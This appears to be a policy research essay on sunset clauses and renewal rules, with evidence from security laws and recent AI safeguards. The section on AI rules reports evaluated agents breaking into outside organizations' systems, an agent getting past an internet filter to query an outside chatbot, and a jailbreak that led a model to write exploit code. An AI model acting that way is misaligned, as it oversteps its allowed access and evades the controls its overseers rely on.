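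PSA Parliaments' *Do Sunset Clauses Work* (2016) examined three British and two Australian anti-terrorism laws and found their sunset clauses ineffective at helping parliaments hold governments to account. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) reports that some critics call such clauses the "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad legislation through.

Blackbourn and McGarrity think the phrase fits ASIO's powers exactly. The Labor opposition accepted the 2003 law only with a three-year limit, which its leader called a "test run". When the limit arrived, a parliamentary committee recommended a five-year extension and Parliament chose ten. In 2012 the official monitor of security laws made nine recommendations about the questioning power, six of which would have constrained it. By 2016 Parliament had adopted one of those six, a ban on killing people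 who try to avoid being taken into custody. Parliament also ordered two more reviews of the same powers, and Blackbourn and McGarrity suspected that conflicting reports would let the main parties pick whichever suited them.

The case for sunsets rests heavily on the US telephone records program, which Congress ended two years after Berman published. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets* notes that Snowden's leaks also came two years before the program ended, and argues that Congress might have left it in place if it had had no expiry date. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that ending the program took both the expiry date and the leaks, because Congress had renewed Section 215 seven times before the leaks. Lauenroth's *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (2025) argues that an expiry date would almost certainly have produced a narrower version of the 2001 authorization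 for military force. That is plausible, given how often Congress amended Section 702 at renewal, though Congress might equally have widened the authorization to cover the Islamic State.

Most of these writers agree on more than their conclusions suggest. De Vries and Molloy argue in *From anti-terrorism legislation to COVID emergency laws* that sunset clauses can restore democratic accountability only where the review is of high quality and uses evidence. Berman argues largely that such reviews did not happen, and the telephone records program ended after two independent reviews and a public debate. The writers disagree about how often a legislature can expect reviews of that kind.

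### What happens to policies that barely pass

Security powers are too few to show how strong institutional inertia is in general. *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter*, by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff, tracks more than 800 state policies that US voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900, all within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. A proposal that wins 50.5 percent of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5 percent, so any later difference between the two groups mostly reflects the result of the vote. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

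A century later, just under 80 percent of the policies that barely passed were in force, compared with just under 40 percent of those that barely failed. Many of the rejected policies passed within the first few decades, but after that the gap stopped narrowing. Differences in importance do not seem to explain the gap, whether Freitas-Groff judged importance himself or used the projected effect on state budgets. When he excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, the gap grew.

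He thinks policies persist mainly because attention fades after the vote. He found no sign that people change their minds about a policy once it is in force, or that policies build up their own support. Policies that affected more people directly, or that received more news coverage before the vote, persisted less. This fits the thirteen MPs in the British debate better than it fits the idea of an agency fighting to keep its power.

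These were ordinary policies, presumably with few expiry dates, so the 80 percent figure measures the inertia that a sunset clause is meant to reverse, not s. If persistence depends mostly on which outcome needs no further action, an expiry date should make a lapse persist too, and Section 215's broad powers have in fact stayed lapsed since 2020. The pattern is also weaker in legislatures, where Freitas-Groff's samples are smaller and rejected tax measures and bills in Congress often passed later in a milder form.

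### What ended the powers that did end

Court rulings helped end indefinite detention in Britain and the telephone records program in the US, and in both cases an approaching expiry date gave the rulings more force. The US deadline also gave more force to Snowden's disclosures, which had not ended the program by themselves.

Some powers, including Britain's 28-day limit and Canada's preventive arrest, were easy to abandon because they had little operational value. But low use was not enough to end a power, as ASIO's detention power and the Australian stop-and-search powers show.

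Changes in who governs also mattered. Britain's new coalition ended the 28-day limit, and Canada's powers lapsed under a minority government. Similarly, the US Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime, expired on March 3, 1801, the last day of John Adams's presidency, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and Parliament*. A party about to lose office has little reason to renew a power that its opponents would inherit.

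Legislative deadlock ended the remaining PATRIOT Act powers in 2020 and Section 702 in 2026. Deadlock is the least selective of these causes, because a legislature that can't agree lets useful and harmful powers lapse alike. It lowers s but also raises e.

### A range for the survival probability

By a rough count, four powers with an expiry date were officially found to be unjustified, unnecessary or ineffective. The table lists what the legislature did each time one of them later came up for renewal.

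| Power | Critical finding | Later extensions | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: detention of foreign suspects | Review committee, December 2003 | 2004 | March 2005 |
| United States: bulk telephone records | Oversight board, January 2014 | None | November 2015 |
| Australia: ASIO's detention power | Monitor, 2012 | 2014, 2018, 2019 | 2020 |
| France: state of emergency | Parliamentary inquiry, July 2016 | July and December 2016, July 2017 | November 2017 |

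After the criticism, legislatures had eleven chances to end these powers and extended them seven times (64 percent). At the first chance, they extended three of the four. Section 702 is harder to classify because the surveillance court's 2022 opinion concerned the FBI's improper searches and did not reject the collection itself. Including it gives eleven extensions in sixteen decisions (69 percent), and four in five at the first chance. A reasonable range for s at any one expiry date is therefore about 0.6 to 0.8.

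Across that range, with the earlier invented numbers and e = 0.1, a temporary measure has a value between −4.5 and −7.5, which is worse than adopting nothing.

The record is more encouraging in two ways. Five years after the critical finding, only ASIO's detention power was still in force in its original form, so repeated expiry dates did better than a single one. Legislators also softened measures when they kept or replaced them. If softening halves the harm a harmful measure does, the temporary measure breaks even at an s of 0.6 instead of 0.3.

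Four or five cases can't support anything more exact, and the count is biased in both directions. Each short extension of the same power counts separately, which raises the figure. Powers that became permanent never come up for renewal again, which lowers it. Scholars also write mostly about controversial powers, which attract the lawsuits, leaks and organized opposition that help to end them. Obscure powers probably survive more often. The reviewers may also have been wrong. The French inquiry found that the emergency's effect had faded, not that it did more harm than good, and a legislator who disagreed could have been right to extend it.

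### What carries over to AI

Fear of blame should carry over to AI almost unchanged. A legislator who let a restriction on a dangerous model expire just before a major cyberattack would face the same accusation as one who ended a wiretap power before a bombing. Reviewers may be even less well informed, because AI companies as well as intelligence agencies would hold much of the evidence, and few legislators can judge a technical evaluation without help.

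Security powers fell mainly on suspects with few allies, while chip monitoring and reporting duties fall on some of the richest companies in the world, which can lobby at every renewal. AI policy may also keep the public attention that most policies lose, and in Freitas-Groff's data, continued attention is associated with less persistence. For a reporting rule, s may therefore lie below 0.6. For a central project, even 0.8 could be too low, because its laboratories, its contractors and the officials who controlled its models would benefit if it continued.

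The importance of a given value of s depends on how fast harm builds up. Three of the four powers lasted between 15 and 22 months after the critical finding, and the fourth, ASIO's detention power, lasted eight years. Such delays are tolerable when harm builds up slowly. Winter and Bullock already treat five years as close to permanent in AI, and officials with sole access to a far more capable system might need only one extension to put themselves beyond removal. The encouraging five-year record would then be of little use. The first expiry date would matter instead, and legislators extended three or four of every five powers at that point. A short first term could be decisive, because the decision on renewal would come before anyone had gained that much of a lead.

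AI can also replace the people whose refusal limits abuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made this argument in 2025 about seizures of power, which have always needed the cooperation of many people who might refuse. It also applies to ordinary monitoring programs. The telephone records program became public because one insider disclosed it, and disclosure is one of the things that ended powers after 2001. If AI systems read most of the chip reports and flagged most of the companies, fewer people would know enough to object or to tell anyone. Automation could reduce inertia in one respect, because fewer employees would have careers that depend on the program, but the company supplying the AI systems would still have a contract to protect.

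Finally, companies hold some of the controls themselves. Anthropic decided who could use Claude Mythos Preview, and no legislature set an end date for that decision. Companies have a commercial reason to widen access, which intelligence agencies never had, so a private restriction may be more likely to end too early than too late. Freitas-Groff guesses that corporate policies don't last as long as public ones, though he is very uncertain. But a company may also benefit from keeping rivals and researchers who criticize it away from its best model. If a temporary law required a company to limit access to a list of approved users, the company could keep the list after the law expired.

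## Safeguards that ended too early, including AI safeguards in 2025 and 2026

An expiry date can also end a measure that people still need. That seems to have happened in 2023 to a US program for guarding dangerous chemicals, and in 2025 to a US law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Both had wide support in Congress and in the industries they covered, so they are better evidence than the disputed expiry of Section 702 about e, the chance that a useful measure ends at its expiry date. Governments and companies have also withdrawn several AI safeguards since January 2025. Most had no expiry date, and several ended before anyone could test them.

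### The chemical security program

According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), about 45,000 US facilities produced, used or stored hazardous chemicals in 2023. The Department of Homeland Security had begun regulating the most dangerous of them in 2007, under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which later ran the program, classed about 3,200 facilities as high-risk. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and computer security. It also had to have its workers and unescorted visitors checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years and could order corrections.

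CISA's *Chemical Security* records that Congress renewed the program for four years in a 2014 law and then extended it three times. The first extension, in January 2019, lasted 15 months. The second was part of the pandemic relief act of March 2020, and the third, signed a day before the deadline in July 2020, ran for three years.

In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the CFATS chemical security program for two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Supporters in the Senate tried a fast-track procedure that a single objection can stop, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. The Senate left for its summer recess, and the program's authority expired on July 28. Paul said "nobody will notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*.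 He argued that companies had had twenty years to secure their sites and would not tear down their fences, and that national rules favor big firms over small ones. Trade groups representing large and small firms had asked for the extension.

CISA canceled its inspections at once. According to its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Laws and Regulations*, it could no longer make facilities report their chemicals or follow their own security plans. When Section 702 lapsed, existing court orders kept the surveillance going for months, but nothing comparable kept the chemical rules in force. An AI reporting duty would probably stop just as abruptly, because it depends on an office with current authority to demand the reports.

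Four months later CISA published estimates of the damage in HS Today's *CFATS Expiration*:

- At least 180 more facilities had acquired chemicals that should have brought them under review.
- Inspectors had been making about 160 visits a month and finding security gaps in more than a third, so hundreds of gaps had probably gone unnoticed.
- About 41,000 people had gained access to dangerous chemicals without a watchlist check.

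These are projections from the program's earlier pace. The last one, for example, seems to assume the old average of 300 new names a day. CISA was also asking Congress to restore the program. Nearly all of the 41,000 were presumably ordinary workers. GAO's later figures are larger. When the authority expired, CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people for roughly $500,000 a year. Officials told GAO that the checks had identified people on the watchlist, but the report does not give a number.

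Paul may have been right about the fences, which companies had already paid for, but his argument does not cover the watchlist, which companies cannot search themselves. When the program lapsed, the chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee had already asked for a study of what ending it would do. "I guess we'll find out this way," he said. Three years later, much of the evidence is lost and nobody can measure the full effect. As of June 2026 CISA had not assessed it, and GAO found that the agency no longer kept the old inspection data in a reliable form.

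Restoring the program has also become harder. CISA's chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The administration's wider staff cuts caused the drop, though CISA might have kept more people if the law had still required inspections. GAO recommended that CISA at least offer voluntary watchlist checks, but the Department of Homeland Security refused. The program was still lapsed in November 2026, according to CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection*.

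### The cyber information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to share data about cyberattacks with each other and with the government by protecting them from some lawsuits, antitrust claims and public disclosure of what they share. Congress set the law to expire after ten years, on September 30, 2025. Legislators were working on a replacement that autumn, but a government shutdown began on October 1 and the law lapsed without a vote against it.

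Congress restored the law on November 12 in the bill that reopened the government, but only until January 30, 2026 (Perkins Coie, *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015*, 2025). After it lapsed again for a few days, President Trump signed a spending bill on February 3 that extended the law to September 30, 2026, retroactive to the original expiry date (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026).

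The first lapse lasted six weeks, and its effect on sharing "appears to have been limited", according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*, which gives no figures. This is plausible because companies could still share data voluntarily, and many probably expected Congress to restore their protection. A retroactive law can repair a gap in legal protection, but it cannot make up for missed chemical plant inspections or recall a released AI model.

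A stopgap spending law has since moved the end date to December 11, 2026. The House version of the annual defense bill would extend the cyber information-sharing law through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked negotiators to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants any long-term renewal to include a free speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). As of early December, Jewish Insider describes both the defense bill and the next stopgap as unsettled, so the information-sharing law could lapse for a third time within days.

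An AI safeguard now depends on this law too. The Treasury Department's new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, brings companies and agencies together to find and fix software flaws quickly. Industry groups told House leaders in July that Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 act's protections, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The groups were lobbying for an extension, but the dependence matters, because companies are less likely to report a flaw if they could be sued for it.

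One senator's objection stood in the way both times. Senate leaders could have gotten around it by spending several days of floor time on a full debate, but they did not think either measure was worth the time. A useful program with no organized opponents may therefore be more likely to lapse at its expiry date than a controversial one, whose supporters know they must fight for it.

### AI rules withdrawn before anyone tested them

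President Biden's executive order on AI lasted less than fifteen months, from October 30, 2023, to January 20, 2025, when Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers to report regularly on large training runs, but never finalized it. No one knows whether those reports would have helped anyone or leaked.

Only some of the protections in another part of Biden's policy ended. A 2024 memorandum told federal agencies to notify people when AI affected a decision about them, let them opt out, and provide human review and appeal. Its replacement in April 2025 kept appeals, human oversight and the agencies' lists of their AI systems, but removed notice and opt-out, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026). The government could still keep track of its own systems, but it became harder for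 the people affected to find out that AI was involved, and those who don't know have little use for a right to appeal.

The chip-export "diffusion" rule was even shorter-lived. The Biden administration issued it in January 2025, days before leaving office. It sorted countries into three groups, limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy, and restricted exports of the weights of the most capable closed models. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. People who see foreign chip stocks as a major route to misuse can argue that it ended too early. The department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries, so others can reasonably say it ended on time.

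The European Union postponed its rules for high-risk AI uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, rather than repealing them. Under the 2024 AI Act, these rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that entered into force on July 27 delayed them until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. The law also strengthened the act by adding bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

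Gaikwad and colleagues note that Colorado also replaced its AI Act in May 2026, about a month before the original act was due to take effect.

The case for a temporary safeguard assumes that it will be tried. In all these cases except the federal memorandum, the government withdrew or delayed the main duties before they had fully applied, so it gained no evidence for its next decision. Other AI rules have lasted but attract less attention. Gaikwad and colleagues report that Congress has not overridden state AI laws, of which there were 131 in 2024.

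### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave a small group of approved partners a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5. Three days later, the company received an order under US export controls to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The Commerce Department issued the order, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

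Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic later identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

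Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models the company tried could produce the same exploit. If so, the order protected almost nobody. But Anthropic has a product to defend, and the government has not published its evidence in similar detail.

The government restored access in two steps, approving Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifting the export controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 returned to users the next day. In between, Anthropic worked with officials to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

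Anthropic announced four commitments alongside the return:

- It will give the government expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and give the government computing power for testing.
- It will work toward a shared voluntary security standard for the industry.

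The announcement does not say whether officials demanded these arrangements as a condition. The suspension lasted 18 days, but the arrangements that followed it have no stated end date. People who worry mainly about misuse may welcome that, but those who worry about power concentration have reason for concern, because an export-control order to one company, issued without a published justification, was followed by closer government access to that company's models. Anthropic objected to the process and asked for a transparent one set in statute. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

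### A dropped pledge and three pauses

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to stop developing models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect from February 24, 2026, dropped that promise. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). There is a serious argument for this exception, since a careful developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But it removes the pledge in a close race, when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest.

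Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some work that summer, though no such pledge required them to. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, it announced on August 18. It kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It had also stopped internal work on its Astra model that did not meet strengthened controls, Reuters reported on August 7. Anthropic, whose models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, halted external cyber evaluations. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

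On September 20, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The timing suggests that the August controls had not blocked every way for an agent to reach outside systems. It does not prove that the first pause was too short, because a longer one might have missed the same flaw.

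The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards in place. That condition has no measured threshold, and OpenAI decides when to end the pause even though it loses money while the pause lasts. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra at further cost to itself, so commercial pressure had not decided everything.

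### How long each instrument lasted

| Instrument | Example | What ended or delayed it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | US order on AI, 2023 | A new president's signature | Under 15 months |
| Agency rule | Chip-export diffusion rule | Commerce Department announcement | Four months |
| Agency order | Suspension of Fable 5 | Commerce Department decision | 18 days |
| Company policy | Anthropic's pause pledge | The company's own revision | About 29 months |
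| Company pause | OpenAI's August training pause | The company's own decision | Two weeks |
| Statute with an expiry date | Chemical security program | One senator's objection near the deadline | About 16 years |
| Statute with an expiry date | Information-sharing law | A shutdown at the deadline | Ten years before its first lapse |
| Statute without an expiry date | EU high-risk AI duties | An amending law | Delayed by 12 to 16 months before starting |

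Statutes lasted longest, though the comparison slightly overstates how much being a statute helps, because measures with wide support are more likely to become statutes. Deadlock protects an ordinary statute from repeal, but a statute with an expiry date ends if legislators miss the deadline to renew it.

Expiry dates matter much less in an executive order or a company policy. The next president can revoke a five-year monitoring order long before the fifth year, or renew it afterward. The date of the next election may therefore be a better guide to when such an order will end than the date in its text.

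### An estimate of e

Two useful laws allow only a rough estimate of how often expiry dates lead to lapses. The chemical program reached four expiry dates from 2019 onward, and the information-sharing law has reached three. Of those seven dates, three led to a lapse (43 percent), and one of those lapses has lasted (14 percent of the dates). If Section 702 also counts as useful, its eight dates bring the total to two lasting lapses in fifteen dates, or 13 percent.

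A reasonable estimate for the probability of a lasting lapse at any one expiry date is therefore about 0.1 to 0.2, so the earlier model's 0.1 is slightly optimistic. The true figure for an ordinary US statute may be lower, because the list was chosen from laws that lapsed and leaves out useful laws that were renewed with little notice. The evidence that the chemical program was useful comes largely from the agency that ran it and the companies that wanted it kept.

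If a useful measure has a 13 percent chance of a lasting lapse at each renewal date, it has about a 43 percent chance of one over four dates. Short terms help against harmful measures, but they also give useful measures more chances to lapse.

This range can change the answer for someone who fears a biological attack more than abuse of the safeguard. Swapping the model's two stakes makes a good measure worth 30 and a harmful one worth −10. With s at 0.6, a temporary measure then scores 10.5 if e is 0.1 and 9 if e is 0.2, compared with 10 for a permanent one.

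### Commercial pressure on AI restrictions

Restrictions on AI products may end faster than security powers because they cost well-organized people money from the first day. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been out for only three days when the June 12 order arrived, but their withdrawal could unsettle firms that relied on AI tools, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*. Anthropic published its objection the same day, and the government lifted the controls within three weeks. By contrast, Britain's detention of foreign suspects under its 2001 law affected no customers, and the suspects waited three years for a ruling from the highest court. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, the quick reversal was good, but a well-founded restriction would have faced the same pressure.

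Competition adds to the pressure to end safeguards early. A company that pauses alone bears the full burden and loses some business to its rivals, while everyone shares the benefit. That was the reasoning behind Anthropic's revised pledge. A statute that binds every developer removes much of that pressure within one country, and Anthropic has asked for rules that apply equally across the industry. Pressure from foreign competitors remains, and opponents of US rules can still cite it at every renewal.

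Industry sometimes wants a safeguard to stay. Chemical companies asked Congress to keep regulating them, partly because the program gave them checks they could not do themselves, but they lost. Business groups are still lobbying to keep the information-sharing law because it protects them, but they have won only short extensions. Industry support therefore does not guarantee that a safeguard survives. In AI, companies already on a list of approved users might defend the list.

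Some safeguards end for reasons other than cost. The US reporting rule would have cost companies very little, but it ended because a new president wanted to undo his predecessor's order.

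## Setting the expiry date and the renewal rule

Drafters cannot choose who will be in office when a temporary measure expires, but they can set how long it runs, what happens if nobody acts, who must agree to a renewal, and which orders stay in force afterward. Each choice affects s, the chance that a harmful measure survives its expiry date, and e, the chance that a useful one ends then. Most choices that lower one raise the other.

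### How long the term should be

The speed of AI progress is a reason to avoid long terms. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time human experts would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that the length of task models could complete with an 80 percent success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Software tests by METR, a research non-profit, imply a doubling time of about four months once Claude Mythos Preview is included. At four months, a 90-day term covers less than one doubling and a two-year term covers six, which is a 64-fold increase. Longer tasks do not translate directly into more danger, and AISI cautions that its tests do not show how models would perform against well-defended systems. But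 a legislature renewing a two-year rule would face very different models from those it had in mind when it passed the rule.

Five years would bring fifteen doublings, or growth of about 33,000-fold, but that figure is useless as a forecast. It depends too heavily on the doubling time, which AISI put at eight months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months three months later. Those estimates give growth of 8-fold and 34-fold over two years, but 180-fold and 7,000-fold over five. The trend also rests on only about a year and a half of data, and the test suite has few difficult tasks left. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, could manage tasks of about 16 minutes. Multiplying that by 33,000 gives more than four years of a person's working time, which is far longer than any task in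 the suite. AISI describes its curve as neither a prediction nor "a fixed law".

Short terms end both useful and harmful measures sooner. The table shows how long a measure would last on average. For every expiry date, it uses values from the middle of the earlier ranges, with s at 0.7 and e at 0.13.

| Term | Growth in task length at a four-month doubling time | Average life of a harmful measure | Average life of a useful measure |
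|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.7-fold | 10 months | 23 months |
| Two years | 64-fold | 6.7 years | 15 years |
| Five years | No reliable figure | 17 years | 38 years |

In every row, the useful measure lasts 2.3 times as long as the harmful one. Changing the term lengthens or shortens both durations by the same factor, so only the decision at the expiry date can separate good measures from bad.

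The table overrates 90-day terms in one respect, because it assumes that legislators consider each renewal as carefully as the last. Attendance at the French votes fell below seventy members by the third extension. Ninety days is also too short to learn much about a reporting rule. Frazier warns that a vague sunset clause leaves companies unsure how much to change their operations, and few would build a reporting system for a rule that might expire in three months. A 90-day term suits an order that halts one model while officials investigate a fault.

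For a statute, a first term of one year and later terms of two years would be a reasonable compromise. One year is three doublings, or 8-fold growth, and an early first decision matters most if officials might use the measure to entrench themselves. The first term should start when the measure begins to operate. Frazier reports that California's privacy agency fell so far behind its deadlines for writing rules that a court postponed them. A one-year sunset counted from signature could have expired before anyone had tried the law.

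The timing of the expiry date within the legislative year also matters. The chemical security program expired as senators were leaving for their summer recess, and the cyber information-sharing law expired on the last day of the US fiscal year, just before a shutdown. A date in the middle of a session, well away from budget deadlines, would lower e while barely reducing s.

### What happens if nobody acts

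An ordinary sunset clause ends a measure unless it is renewed. Under the EU AI Act, some of the European Commission's powers to adopt delegated acts instead continue by default. Delegated acts are rules that amend or supplement parts of a law without a full legislative process. The Commission can use them, for example, to change the list of high-risk uses of AI.

According to the European Commission's *Article 97*, most of these powers run for five years from August 1, 2024. The Commission must report on them at least nine months before that period ends. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects at least three months before the end. If neither objects by the deadline in spring 2029, they run until 2034.

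Tacit extension makes a good measure very unlikely to lapse (e) but a harmful one more likely to survive (s). Suppose e falls from 0.13 to 0.01 and s rises from 0.7 to 0.95. With the model's original stakes, where a harmful measure loses 30 and a good one gains 10, the value of the temporary measure falls from −6.15 to −9.3, barely better than −10 for a permanent one. With the stakes swapped, it rises from 9.55 to 10.1, slightly above 10 for a permanent one. People who fear an attack more than an abusive office could therefore prefer tacit extension, the European form, though they would gain very little over a permanent law.

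The European version also lets either institution revoke the powers at any time, a safeguard those numbers don't reflect. The revocation takes effect the day after publication unless it names a later date, and neither the Commission nor the other institution can veto it. Congress, by contrast, needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority to end a national emergency. If a drafter wants a measure to continue by default, one chamber should be able to stop it alone.

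A middle course is to keep a smaller measure in force if the legislature does not act. For example, Britain's limit on detention before charge fell back from 28 days to 14 without a new law. An AI statute could end an office's power to license training runs on the expiry date but continue a simple duty to report them for another year. This would make an accidental lapse less harmful, and supporters could no longer warn legislators that a vote against renewal would leave nothing in place.

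Deadlock is harder to handle, because it can end a measure that most legislators support. One remedy is a single automatic extension of, say, 60 days if one chamber has passed a renewal and the other has not voted on it. That would have kept the chemical program running through the Senate's summer recess, since the House had voted to renew it. The extension has to depend on a recorded vote, or leaders who like a measure could prolong it by never scheduling one. Even with that condition, the extension would apply to good and bad measures alike, and it would probably have prolonged the broad Section 215 power in March 2020.

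A guaranteed vote is a more targeted fix. The statute or the chamber's rules could require a final vote on any renewal bill before the expiry date, so that a single senator could not hold it up. Legislatures sometimes ignore such duties, as Congress has with its six-monthly reviews of national emergencies. But supporters of an expiring law would have more reason to insist on the vote, because the law would lapse without it, whereas skipping a review did not end an emergency.

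An expiry date also needs someone to enforce it. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to withdraw troops from hostilities after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, found that Congress had acted to enforce the limit only once. A reporting duty is easier to end, because companies can stop sending reports when the law lapses. A central AI project is more like a troop deployment, because the officials who would have to obey the expiry date would already control the models.

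### Who renews, and by what majority

Most legislatures renew temporary powers by simple majority. Israel had been under a state of emergency since its creation, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) observed, under a law that limits each emergency to a year but allows endless renewal by simple majority. He proposed a "supermajoritarian escalator" for emergencies after terrorist attacks, with the required majority rising as the emergency goes on:

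1. The executive may act alone for one week, or for two weeks at most if the legislature is not in session.
2. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
3. The next two months require 60 percent.
4. The two months after that require 70 percent.
5. Every further two months require 80 percent.

Ackerman expected the escalator to end emergencies and also to give presidents a reason to use the powers cautiously, since they would soon need the opposition's votes. He thought the governing party would find it harder to campaign as the country's savior if the emergency depended on the minority's consent. Legislators who care about civil liberties could vote for the first extensions to show that they take terrorism seriously, then vote against later ones. He would also have the threshold fall at the same rate it rose, ten points every two months, so that a government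 could not let an emergency lapse and declare a new one the next day by simple majority.

The French votes of 2015 to 2017 are a rough test. The table shows the National Assembly votes in favor of each extension as a share of votes cast and as a share of all 577 members.

| Vote | In favor, of votes cast | In favor, of all members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 98.9% | 95.5% |
| February 2016 | 87.2% | 36.7% |
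| May 2016 | 69.7% | 8.0% |
| July 2016 | 95.0% | 84.7% |
| December 2016 | 90.0% | 49.9% |
| July 2017 | 91.3% | 23.7% |

If the required majority had risen one step on the escalator with each extension, the May 2016 vote would have needed 70 percent and fallen just short, ending the emergency that month. The Assembly could easily have restarted it after the truck attack in Nice in July. The later extensions would have passed even at 80 percent, although a parliamentary inquiry had found by then that the emergency's effect had faded. Few opponents turned up, which weakens a supermajority rule that counts only those voting.

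When all members are counted, only the two votes held just after attacks reach 80 percent, and the December 2016 vote falls one short of a simple majority of 289. More members would have attended if their absence had counted as a no, so the actual totals would have been different. But a simple majority of all members may be a better renewal rule than 60 percent of those present, because supporters would have to attend for the renewal to pass.

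In the United States, a 70 percent threshold in both chambers would have ended the broad Section 215 power in May 2011, when renewal won 62 percent of the House vote. That was two years before Snowden revealed the telephone records program that relied on it. The same threshold would have blocked the 2015 law that shut the program down, because that law also renewed the expiring powers and won 68 percent of the Senate vote. It would not have hurt the chemical program, which had almost unanimous support in the House and lapsed because the Senate never voted on it. A high threshold mainly lowers s, and a guaranteed vote mainly lowers e, so a drafter who sets a high threshold should also guarantee a vote.

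Cole thinks the escalator "might even work" at ending emergencies on time, but he objects that duration is often a small part of the problem. The mass detentions he examines, from the raids on suspected radicals in 1919 and 1920 to the arrests after September 11, were wrong because officials detained people without individual grounds for suspicion. Most such detentions would happen before any supermajority vote was due. He also argues that the need for better intelligence is not temporary, so a rule designed to end powers within about seven months does not suit it.

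A renewal threshold that rises over time is a poor fit for much of AI policy. The public's fear recedes after a terrorist attack, but models keep improving, and the need for reports on large training runs may well grow. A rising threshold fits an order to shut down a particular model much better. Under Ackerman's schedule, the June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline for 18 days would have needed a vote of Congress within a week or two.

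Cole also recalls the Emergency Detention Act of 1950, which allowed the government to detain people it considered dangerous during a declared emergency. No president ever declared one under the act, but the FBI used it to justify spying on Americans so it could keep a list of people to detain, which had more than 26,000 names by 1954. A standby power to halt AI training could similarly give officials a reason to watch developers for years before any emergency, so the expiry date should cover the preparations as well as the power.

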